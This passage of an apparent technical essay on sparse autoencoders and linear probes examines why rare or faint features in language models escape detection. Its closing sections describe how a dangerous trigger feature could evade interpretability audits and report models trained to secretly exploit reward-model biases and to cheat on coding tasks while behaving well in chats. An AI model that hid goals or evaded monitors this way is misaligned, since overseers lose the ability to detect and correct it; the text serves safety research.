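Larger dictionaries also used some of their latents for finer versions of concepts that smaller ones already had. One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Other latents were new, such as a group about earthquakes that appeared only in the two larger dictionaries.

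A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no dedicated latent. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would identify together. Someone who monitors single latents would still miss the concept.

### Dark matter

Two months later, Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's July 2024 updates that the largest dictionary had found only a small fraction of the model's features. It contained about 13 million, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about small coffee shops and could answer questions about street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places. That would suggest at least 100 times as many features in total, or more than a billion, most of them correspondingly rarer.

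Olah compared these features to dark matter, which astronomers know only through its effects. Some might fire only on a particular passage the model had memorised. He thought features below a certain frequency might remain impossible to resolve unless someone found a far more efficient way to learn dictionaries.

The argument gives a good reason to expect many missing features, but the estimate of their number is weak. A model doesn't need a feature for an intersection to answer a question about it. With a thousand street features, it could describe about half a million intersections as pairs of streets, and the earlier experiments on binding found that models can combine concepts in this way. Nobody has established whether a coffee shop has its own feature or is represented by a combination of more common ones.

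### Curved features can use up latents

The features discussed so far each needed only one latent, but some features may vary continuously within several dimensions. The circle of weekdays is one candidate. Michaud and colleagues showed that an autoencoder can use many latents for such a feature. When they trained autoencoders on points around a circle, each latent covered a wide arc if there were 4 latents and a narrow one if there were 24. Each increase in the number of latents lowered the loss slightly, until the loss levelled off at several dozen latents.

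If these small gains come from a very common feature, they can outweigh the gain from discovering a rare one. Suppose that the loss on a curved feature falls as n^(−β) when it has n latents, and that its frequency is p₁. One more latent then saves about

p₁βn^(−β−1),

whereas a latent for an ordinary feature of frequency p and strength 1 saves p. Training should keep adding latents to the curved feature until the two savings are equal.

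Michaud and colleagues simulated this with s = 1.5, making the most common feature curved and all the others ordinary. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The formula gives nearly the same result when β is 0.1. At the balance point, about 97 million latents cover the curved feature, and the remaining 3.3 million each cover one ordinary feature.

If every feature is curved in this way, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N, when β is larger than s − 1. When β is smaller than s − 1, it grows only as N^((1+β)/s). With s = 1.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found fivefold.

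Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real networks, because they don't know either exponent. For artificial features on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But these features always fired at the same strength. When the strength varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Real features probably vary in strength, which the researchers consider the strongest argument against the problem.

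If many latents in a trained autoencoder shared one curved feature, their directions should be nearly parallel. But few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries had a very close neighbour. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, but in the one that Michaud and colleagues examined, these neighbours were all dead. So curved features probably don't take up most of the latents in the Gemma dictionaries. In an image model, a larger fraction of latents had close neighbours, though these might be duplicates.

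### Is the unexplained part made of rare features?

The reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Whether rare features could account for this remainder depends on the exponent s. If all features are equally strong, those beyond the first million account for less than 0.1% of the variance when s is 1.5, but 32% under Zipf's law (s = 1) with a billion features.

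In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) used a linear formula to predict an autoencoder's error, the part of the activation vector it fails to reconstruct, from the original activation vector. The formula predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger and smaller autoencoders also had large errors on mostly the same passages.

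Predictable error need not come from missing rare features. If an autoencoder captured every feature but returned every vector 20% too short, its error would be perfectly predictable. But missing features can also contribute to the predictable part of the error. Engels and colleagues found fewer unlearned features in the unpredictable part, so that part may well consist mostly of other kinds of error.

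The size of the remainder is a poor guide to the number of rare features. A million missing features that each fire once in a billion tokens at strength 1 would together add only 0.001 to the average squared error, compared with a total squared activation of about 100 in the layer with 100 active features. An autoencoder could therefore miss all of them and still reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly.

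### Tests with known features

With artificial data, researchers choose the features, so they can count how many an autoencoder finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. The features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents, enough for every feature, and set the average number of active latents to match the average number of active features.

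Four standard sparse autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of which were among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, while the others let the number vary.

An autoencoder can reconstruct well and still miss most features because some features are much more common than others. The most common 8% account for slightly more than half of all activity, so an autoencoder that finds only those explains about half of the variance. The autoencoders must have explained the rest with latents that did not match any single feature well.

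The same three designs still failed when Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, so rarity was not the only cause. The designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

The test is also harder than recovering features from a typical language-model layer. By the earlier formula for basis pursuit, recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 140 dimensions even when the true directions are known, and this test had only 100. A feature overlaps with its closest neighbour by about 0.35 on average, whereas the overlap would be below 0.1 for a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions. TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions could still be learned, but the 7–9% is not an estimate for real models.

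*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and 34 active on average. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature can fire only when a more general one does. Each feature's overlap with its closest neighbour averages 0.15, about what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

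Each latent was scored on how well it detected its closest feature, using F1, which penalizes both false positives and misses and equals 1 for perfect detection. The best autoencoder design reached about 0.88. Probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available but the autoencoders failed to isolate it.

One design that selects latents one at a time explained the most variance but matched the features poorly. As the researchers made the directions overlap more, it explained more variance and matched the features less well. This weakens the evidence from Vompa's experiment, in which a similar design gave the best reconstructions of a language model's activations, because better reconstruction may not have meant better recovery of features.

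The benchmark doesn't test extreme rarity. Its rarest features have a base frequency of 5 in 10,000, so they occur about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples. A feature that fires once in a billion tokens would occur 100,000 times only in a dataset of 100 trillion tokens.

### Choosing better training data

One way to find rarer features is to train the autoencoder on text where they are more common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used a small sample of text on a subject to search a large general corpus for similar passages, and continued training an existing autoencoder on those passages. For physics, they expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million. The specialised autoencoder had latents associated with more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on general text.

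This raises p directly. If a feature fires on one token in a billion overall but on one in 100,000 in the selected text, 10 million selected tokens contain about 100 examples. Getting as many from unselected text would take 100 billion tokens. But the search can only collect examples that the corpus already contains, and someone has to choose the subject.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether specialised dictionaries are more useful. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it learned to rely on gender. They then removed the latents most responsible for this and measured the classifier's accuracy on each combination of gender and profession. The specialised dictionaries had been trained on another 8 million tokens, which a search had selected using just five biographies. The table gives the lowest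 of the four accuracies.

| Latents per dictionary | Classifier retrained afterwards? | General dictionaries | Specialised dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | no | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| 32,768 | yes | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| 4,096 | no | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| 4,096 | yes | 57.1% | 88.5% |

The gain is largest when latents are scarce, as we would expect from the frequency threshold. With the full dictionaries, retraining the classifier reduced the gain from 12.5 percentage points to 0.5. Gender isn't a rare concept, so the experiment is better evidence for specialised dictionaries in general than for their ability to find very rare features.

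### Giving rare cases more weight

The same researchers tried changing the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a batch of inputs, in which one badly reconstructed example hardly counts. They replaced the average with a *tilted* loss,

(1/t) ln[average of e^(tL)],

where L is the loss on one input and t controls the emphasis on large losses. Suppose that 999 inputs have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3. The ordinary average is 1.002. With t = 10, the tilted loss is 2.3, and almost the whole update comes from the one bad example. As t increases further, the tilted loss approaches the largest loss in the batch.

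In a small language model trained on children's stories, this reduced the error on rare words but slightly raised the average error. In the physics experiment, adding the tilt to the selected data further increased the share of rare words that had latents. The latents also responded more broadly, which helps to detect a concept but makes it harder to control precisely. Muhamed and colleagues warn that large values of t can make training slow and unstable. The accuracy gains in the table came from using the selected data without the tilt.

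A tilted loss gives more weight to whatever the autoencoder reconstructs worst, which isn't always what is rare. A faint feature causes little error even when the autoencoder misses it completely, so the tilt does little to help the autoencoder learn features that are both rare and faint.

### Correcting updates for frequency

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, keep the frequency weighting in the loss but change how quickly each latent learns. Ordinary gradient updates are on average proportional to a feature's frequency, so a feature that fires on one input in a million takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as one that fires on 1%. Adam, the optimizer used to train most autoencoders, rescales the updates, but in the paper's simplified analysis the rarer feature still takes at least 100 times as long. Their method,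 BeFOND, divides out the frequency. They prove that all directions then approach their best values at the same rate, provided that the model's assumptions about how often latents fire, alone and together, match the data.

BeFOND also replaces the usual one-step encoder with repeated rounds in which overlapping latents compete to explain the input. On a version of SynthSAEBench with one latent for every feature, it detected the rarest quarter of features better than every other method tested.

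The researchers then trained dictionaries of 524,288 latents on Gemma-2-2B and measured how accurately a single latent could identify a concept, averaging over 113 classification tasks. After about 6 million tokens, BeFOND matched a Gemma Scope autoencoder trained on 8 billion. After 50 million tokens, its accuracy was 78.9%, against 77.4% for Gemma Scope. Enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 524,288 latents raised BeFOND's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 points for two standard designs.

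Much of this seemingly enormous saving in data may have little to do with rare features. One of the standard designs also reached 77.4% after only 50 million tokens, so this benchmark evidently doesn't require billions. BeFOND changes both the encoder and the learning rule, and the comparison with Gemma Scope doesn't separate their effects.

Faster learning also doesn't change the loss, so if latents are scarce, the best use of them is still to cover the features with the largest pa². The correction helps most when the dictionary has spare latents and the training data contain some examples of the rare feature. A feature that fires once per billion tokens has only a 5% chance of occurring at all in 50 million tokens.

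## Can a probe find what a dictionary misses?

Peng and colleagues proved that dictionaries tend to recover common features first. A linear probe avoids this problem if a researcher can name the rare feature and find examples of it. But the feature is absent from nearly every token of ordinary text, so there are many chances for crosstalk to trigger the probe falsely, even if this is very unlikely on any one token.

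### How many alarms would be real

Suppose, in an idealised case, that a layer has d = 4,096 dimensions, features have random directions, and the probe's direction exactly matches that of the feature it is meant to detect. On every token, 100 other features are active at strength 1. By the signal-to-noise formula for bundles, their crosstalk has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16, so the target feature at strength 1 raises the probe's output by 6.4 standard deviations.

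Suppose that the probe catches a fraction H of the feature's occurrences and also fires on a fraction F of the other tokens. The share of its alarms that are real is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

The table applies this to a feature that fires once in a million tokens, with crosstalk assumed to be normally distributed. The third column is for the case where the feature fires at full strength every time.

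| Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms per million tokens | Real alarms | Missed at full strength | Missed at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (halfway) | 687 | 0.15% | 0.07% | 50% |
| 4 | 32 | 3% | 0.8% | 79% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 76% | 8% | 96% |
| 5.5 | 0.02 | 98% | 18% | 99% |

As before, the halfway threshold produces almost 700 false alarms for every correct detection. Raising the threshold to 5 standard deviations makes about three quarters of the alarms correct, and the probe still catches 92% of occurrences.

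The probe does much worse on a feature at half strength. If the feature never fired more strongly than that, only 11% of the alarms at a threshold of 5 standard deviations would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the threshold would have to be 5.7 standard deviations, and the probe would then catch 0.6% of occurrences.

Rarity hurts a probe less than low feature strength does. If we again want half of the alarms to be real, the probe can catch 95% of the occurrences of a full-strength feature that fires once in a million tokens, and still 63% for one that fires once in a billion. The tail of the bell curve falls so steeply that the threshold only has to rise from about 4.8 to 6.1 standard deviations. Rarity matters more for a dictionary, where halving a feature's strength lowers its priority only as much as making it four times rarer.

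### Learning the direction

A real probe has to learn its direction from examples. With simple averaging over n examples, its cosine similarity with the true direction is about 1/√(1 + 100/n), as for dictionaries. The separation shrinks by the same factor:

| Examples | Separation | Caught with a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 86% |

Finding 1,000 natural examples of a feature that fires once in a million tokens would mean searching about a billion tokens. A researcher can avoid the search by writing examples or having a language model write them, but the probe may then learn another difference between the examples and ordinary text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human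 ones in a space. A probe trained on this dataset and then run on 2.8 million tokens of other text responded most strongly to punctuation.

Related features cause another kind of false alarm, which the calculation leaves out because it assumes random directions. A feature that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the target and fires on one token in a thousand would set off the probe slightly more than half the time at a threshold of 5 standard deviations. This would add about 550 false alarms per million tokens to the previous 0.29. Including examples of the related feature in training could make the readout perpendicular to it, which would remove these false alarms. But it would also lower the target's separation from 6.4 to 3.8, so the probe would catch only 12% of the target's occurrences at the same threshold.

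### Chess and Othello

Board games allow a direct comparison between probes and dictionaries because researchers can list many of the properties that a network should represent. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small language models that had learned chess and Othello only from lists of moves. For chess, they defined 768 properties, one for each pairing of the 12 kinds of piece with the 64 squares. They trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders per game and evaluated them with two scores.

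*Coverage* finds the latent that best detects each property and averages these latents' F1 scores. For each property, *board reconstruction* uses every latent with at least 95% precision and counts the property as present if any of them is active.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
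| Best autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A coverage of 0.48 doesn't mean the dictionary contained 48% of the properties, since a dictionary with a mediocre detector for every property would score the same. The much higher reconstruction scores indicate that the dictionaries kept most of the information about the board but often spread one property over several latents. Someone using a single latent to detect a knight on f3 would often be wrong, even though all the latents together might give the right answer.

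Rarity probably explains little of this gap. A chessboard holds at most 32 pieces, so the 768 properties are true up to 4% of the time on average, far more often than once in a million tokens. So a probe trained on labels can be much more accurate than the best single latent even for fairly common properties.

### Scarce and unbalanced examples

Kantamneni and colleagues gave dictionaries a better chance by training probes on up to 128 latents at once. They expected this to help most when labelled examples were few or unreliable, because each latent may already represent a meaningful concept. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks included recognising basketball players' names and happy tweets. The main experiments used Google's Gemma-2-9B.

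To imitate how a practitioner would choose a probe, the researchers tried five ordinary methods on the model's activations and picked the one with the best validation score for each task. They then repeated the selection with latent-based probes added. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, a latent-based probe had the best validation score on 14 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also did not improve the average score with as few as two training examples, or when positive examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data. When the researchers corrupted some of the labels, ordinary logistic regression did at least as well on average as a latent-based probe.

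The latents could also be narrower than they seemed. One latent identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, but it didn't fire at all on the French translation. On eight datasets changed in ways such as translating the text or altering names, latent-based probes often generalised worse than ordinary ones.

Benchmark noise probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that a test based on the same 113 tasks was the most reliable of the six examined, with scores varying by only about 0.2% between random seeds. Chanin also tested probes on latents using synthetic data with many more features than the dictionaries had latents. For single features common enough to be in the dictionary, probe accuracy rose with the dictionary's quality, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.76. For rarer features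 that the dictionary was unlikely to contain, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.23. So improving a dictionary's existing latents may do little to help find a feature it lacks.

These comparisons still provide little evidence about extremely rare features. A feature present in 5% of examples is 50,000 times as common as one that fires once in a million tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues also scored probes by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher reading than a random negative one, which doesn't depend on how common the feature is. In the idealised calculation, the half-strength feature has an AUC of 0.988, but a probe with its threshold set so that half its alarms were real would miss more than 99% of occurrences. In the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, probes for the most common quarter of features had an average AUC of 0.9999, but they still missed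 about 3% of occurrences, and about 2% of their detections were false alarms. For rare features, researchers need to report the false-alarm rate at the threshold they would use in practice.

### The strongest tokens

So far we have treated each token separately, but a concept often extends over a whole passage. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly concepts register on individual tokens, which can be pieces of text or patches of an image. The scores formed a rough bell curve around zero when a concept was absent, much as crosstalk would, and most scores still fell within the same range when it was present. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens without it.

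Even so, most images containing a concept had at least one token above that level. Goldberg and colleagues therefore flagged a text or image whenever its strongest reading passed a threshold. With linear probes on a Llama model, this method gave an F1 of 0.83 on a set of everyday photographs, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative, asking the model directly. On texts labelled with emotions, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.45, so detection there remained poor. For most concepts, the method worked best with a threshold that only the strongest 5–10% of the concept's own tokens passed. Lower thresholds caught more of the concept's tokens but let in too much noise.

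They attribute the strong tail to attention. Suppose an attention head reads from a concept's direction and writes its output along the same direction. A token with a high reading attends mostly to other tokens with high readings, so it gets a bigger boost than a token with a low one. Over several layers, this widens the gaps between the strongest tokens and the rest. The widening stops when attention falls almost entirely on a few extreme tokens and the others at the top all get nearly the same boost. Removing such heads from real models narrowed the gaps more than removing random heads did.

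This is encouraging for rare concepts, because the probe needs a strong reading on only one token. If a passage has 20 tokens about a concept and each has an independent 10% chance of a strong reading, at least one will be strong 88% of the time. With only two such tokens, the chance falls to 19%, so the probe could easily miss a brief mention.

Taking the maximum also gives crosstalk more chances to set off the probe by mistake. If the crosstalk on each token were independent, a 1,000-token text without the feature would have a 50% chance of setting off a probe with the halfway threshold in the idealised layer. With a threshold of 5 standard deviations, the chance would be about 0.03%. The 98th percentile, which Goldberg and colleagues used to compare distributions, would be far too low a threshold for rare features, since 20,000 out of every million tokens without the concept exceed it.

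The weak readings may come from imprecise labels rather than faint features. The labels cover whole regions and spans of text, so some tokens labelled "joy" may have little to do with joy. Concepts taken from sparse autoencoders were a partial exception, because detection worked about equally well with strict and loose thresholds. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that autoencoder training already removes much of the weak activity.

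### What a probe's score leaves open

A low score from a linear probe doesn't prove that a network lacks a concept. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether a network trained on Othello moves keeps track of the board. Linear probes gave poor results, while nonlinear ones predicted the position accurately. The linear probes were trained to classify pieces as black or white, and later ones succeeded by classifying them as "mine" or "yours". A piece's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is. A linear probe can't compute this either-or combination from those two features alone, so the first ones failed even though the network had the information.

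Linear probes can also fail on other codes. When two features share one dimension, a linear decoder explains at most half of each feature's variance. Binding by multiplication can make a concept undetectable along any single direction. Shi and colleagues add that a direction computed as the difference between two averages misses a property that changes only the spread of the activations.

A high probe score also doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe reads, since probes can succeed even on networks with random weights. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing single neurons that detected French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may recognise French in several places, which would explain why removing one detector had little effect. If a probe is only meant to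 serve as an alarm, it may not matter whether the network uses the signal, as long as the signal remains reliable.

### Known and unknown concepts

Probes also require someone to think of the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains much of the disagreement about whether sparse autoencoders are useful. Simpler methods tend to work better on tasks that start from a known concept, such as detecting basketball players or steering a model towards a given topic. One reason is that a dictionary's latents are computed from the activations, so they can't contain more information about the concept than the activations do. Dictionaries are more useful for discovering unknown concepts.

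In one example, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Researchers found that before the model began the second line, latents were active for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that would end the line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and experiments that changed the activations confirmed it. A probe for "rabbit" could also have detected this, but nobody would have had a reason to train one.

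A latent that fires on only some occurrences of a concept is too unreliable to serve as an alarm, but it can still help researchers discover the concept. They can then label new examples directly, check whether the concept predicts what they are studying, and use the labels to train a probe.

This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't settle how valuable dictionaries are. Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept the distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts. Some newer results suggest that dictionaries may also become more competitive on such problems.

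"Unknown" also has a fairly weak meaning here, which is that the researcher couldn't specify in advance which concept would answer the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For instance, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts which headlines people click. The argument doesn't show that dictionaries can find concepts that are both unfamiliar and rare. A dictionary can suggest only what its latents respond to, so if it misses such a concept, the researcher has no starting point for labelling examples.

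## Could a feature that matters for safety stay hidden?

Dictionaries leave out features that are too rare or too faint, and a probe needs someone to name the concept and supply examples. These limits suggest a worry that we can write as an argument:

1. Some dangerous behaviour depends on a feature in the network's activations, for instance one that responds to a particular trigger.
2. That feature is rare in the data that researchers use to interpret the network.
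3. Their methods favour features that are common or account for much of the activations' variance.
4. Researchers may therefore miss the feature, and the behaviour with it.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but each premise is true in some cases and false in others.

### A rare act may use common features

Dangerous behaviour may not need a feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for lying, power-seeking, sycophancy, backdoors in code, and dangerous content such as how to make biological weapons. Changing the activity of such latents affected the model's output. Most of these concepts are fairly common in text. If a model uses the same deception feature when it deceives a user as when it reads a spy novel, a dictionary can find that feature no matter how rarely the model deceives anyone.

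Some features seem to work this way. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the AI assistant.

The different uses must then be told apart. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of these latents, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. If one token in 1,000 concerns deception, and the model itself deceives someone on one token in a million, even a perfect detector for the shared feature would give about 1,000 alarms for each real case.

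Shi and colleagues point out that a latent with a clear description may also have nothing to do with the behaviour, so researchers still have to change the latent and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Rare in which data?

A feature can be rare in the data that researchers study even if the network saw many examples of it in training. If a model trains on 10 trillion tokens, a feature that fires once in a billion tokens occurs 10,000 times, but it occurs only about ten times in the 10 billion tokens used to train a dictionary. Fine-tuning can widen this gap, because a small, specialised dataset may contain thousands of examples of something that ordinary text never includes.

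A feature may also never fire on the available data. If it doesn't fire in N randomly chosen tokens, we can be 95% confident only that its frequency is below about 3/N. For 10 billion tokens, that limit is 3 in 10 billion, so a model that processes a trillion tokens a day could still activate the feature about 300 times a day. This limit holds only if the sample resembles the text the model meets in use and researchers would recognise the feature if it fired. A feature can be missed just because it is rare, and auditing would be harder still if the network had learned to conceal it.

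### The network has to read the feature too

The best reply to the argument is that a feature can't affect behaviour unless later layers can read it, and their readings are subject to the same crosstalk as a probe's. Suppose that, in the idealised layer with 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, a single neuron starts the dangerous behaviour whenever its reading of a one-in-a-million feature passes a threshold.

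The neuron then has the same limits as the probe. If false activations are as rare as real occurrences of the feature, the neuron could respond to nearly all occurrences at full strength but hardly any at half strength. So if the behaviour reliably follows the trigger and hardly ever happens without it, the feature must be strong when it fires. A probe along the neuron's readout direction would then detect the feature as well as the neuron does.

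Rarity therefore hides the feature in the dataset as a whole, but not on the tokens where it fires. There it contributes about 1% of the activation vector's squared length, as much as any other active feature. Averaged over all tokens, its share is about one part in 100 million.

However, the researcher doesn't know which direction the network has learned to read, and so would have to notice an unfamiliar 1% of a single activation vector. A dictionary that explained all the other features perfectly would leave only the unknown one, but the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The extra feature would make up only about 3% of a remainder that size and would be easy to overlook.

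### What a simple probe can miss

Later layers can combine features, so a neuron could respond only when three features are active together. If each is active independently on 1% of tokens, all three coincide on one token in a million. Before the layer that combines them, there is no rare feature to find. A dictionary might contain a latent for each of the three, and all of them could look harmless. The combination may get its own direction in later layers, so checking several layers helps, but researchers still need examples of the three features occurring together to learn that direction.

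A network can also add up many faint features. In the same idealised layer, a feature of strength 0.2 raises a probe's reading by only 1.3 standard deviations, too little for the probe to be a useful alarm. If 25 such features are active at once, a neuron that reads all of them gets a total signal of 5, against crosstalk with a standard deviation of 0.78. The signal is then 6.4 standard deviations, the same as for a single feature at full strength.

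How well this hides the 25 features depends on when else they fire. If they always fire together, they amount to one full-strength feature whose direction is their sum, and a dictionary should be as likely to learn it as any other feature of the same frequency. They are better hidden if each often fires alone in ordinary text, because then only the combination is unusual.

### A small component with a large effect

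Methods that prioritise variance would also miss important features if a small part of the activations had a large effect on behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found such a part in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a tiny change in one layer's activation vector would change the final layer's vectors at the same and later positions. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts and combined the result with the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. This gives every token a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The *J-space component* of a vector is the part that a few of these directions can reproduce when added with positive weights.

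In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues estimated a vector for each concept by recording the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component, built from 16 token directions, and the remainder. They then used each part separately to replace the chosen item with a different one inside the model.

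In another experiment, the model answered questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the spider first. The researchers replaced the representation of the intermediate concept with that of another concept, such as an ant, and checked whether the answer changed to match.

| | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
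|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the J-space component | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when swapping the J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Same, with the concept's J-space readings held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first task counted as a success if the new item entered the model's five most likely outputs, and the second if the new answer became the most likely output. The last row suggests the remainder affects the answer mostly by changing the J-space component in later layers.

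A dictionary that ranks features by pa² would give a component with 6.5% of the variance the same priority as a full-strength feature about 15 times rarer. These results are good evidence that variance is a poor guide to effect, but the percentages from the naming experiment need care because the researchers rescaled both parts to the same size. The J-space component is naturally about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling nearly quadrupled its relative strength. The 59% and 5% therefore compare effects at equal size, not the parts' natural contributions. The researchers also chose the token directions for their effect on output, which makes the component's success at naming less surprising. The two-step questions are a better test because the intermediate concept never appears in the output.

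This is partly because later layers amplify these directions. In the middle of the model, the next feed-forward layer responded to them up to about ten times as strongly as to random directions. Amplification alone doesn't make a faint feature easier to distinguish from crosstalk, because it strengthens both. But training could also keep other features away from an important direction. If the crosstalk along that direction had a tenth of the usual variance, a feature at about a third of normal strength would be as readable as a full-strength feature elsewhere. The lower crosstalk would help a probe along that direction as much as it helps the network.

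Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, partly replicated the study on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on the model's reports. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model is less capable or because of errors in the replication. Nanda found the evidence for some kind of working memory convincing but had doubts about the finer details.

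The concepts in these experiments, such as sports and animals, were not rare. The study shows that a faint component can be important, but it doesn't measure how well researchers can find a feature that hardly ever fires.

### Finding a direction without examples

The lens also weakens the third premise, because it doesn't favour common or high-variance features. It gives a direction to every token in the vocabulary, including those that never occur in the sample. According to Nanda's commentary, ten prompts of 128 tokens are almost enough to build a good lens. A dictionary could hardly learn a one-in-a-million feature from those 1,280 tokens, but the lens may give a usable direction for a rare word.

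This works only for concepts that correspond closely to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, shows up as separate readings for "prompt" and "injection". A concept with no short name may not show up clearly.

Averaging can also make rarity a problem again. Suppose a feature affects the output only when a second condition holds, which happens on one token in a million. The effect then appears in the average at a millionth of its full size. If the condition never holds in the sample, and a ReLU blocks the effect whenever the condition is absent, the effect doesn't appear in the average at all.

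Some computations don't depend on the J-space either. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage, but it still continued the text in Spanish. The model also used the length of a line to decide where to break it, without any number appearing in the lens. They caution that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way.

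### Models with planted behaviour

Researchers can test detection directly by training a model to misbehave and then looking for signs of the misbehavior inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to two such models.

Marks and colleagues had trained one of them to believe that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. It learned to exploit these biases without revealing this. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens, even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" This never happened in a comparison model without the planted objective. The *logit lens*, a simpler method that applies the final output matrix directly to earlier layers, showed neither word.

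MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained the other model on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, and then on coding tasks. It learned to cheat often, and it also misbehaved in ways nobody had directly trained. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's top ten. A version without this training showed almost none. The count was already substantial after training on the documents alone, rose during the coding training and fell somewhat after safety training.

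In both cases, the planted feature was common in the researchers' prompts. Even if "reward" had appeared only on the first token of every 1,000-token response, it would have been a thousand times as frequent as a feature that fires once in a million tokens. Training a model to have a planted feature may also make that feature easier to detect. Nanda warns that such training can cause a model to represent the planted subject all the time. He cites Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations. A tendency that develops gradually over long and varied training may leave much weaker traces on unrelated text.

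The coding model is closer to the original worry. Prompts unrelated to code gave no signal at any stage of training. After safety training, the model behaved well in chat-like evaluations but still misbehaved on longer coding tasks. A researcher who studied only conversations would have missed the feature, even though it was common in code.

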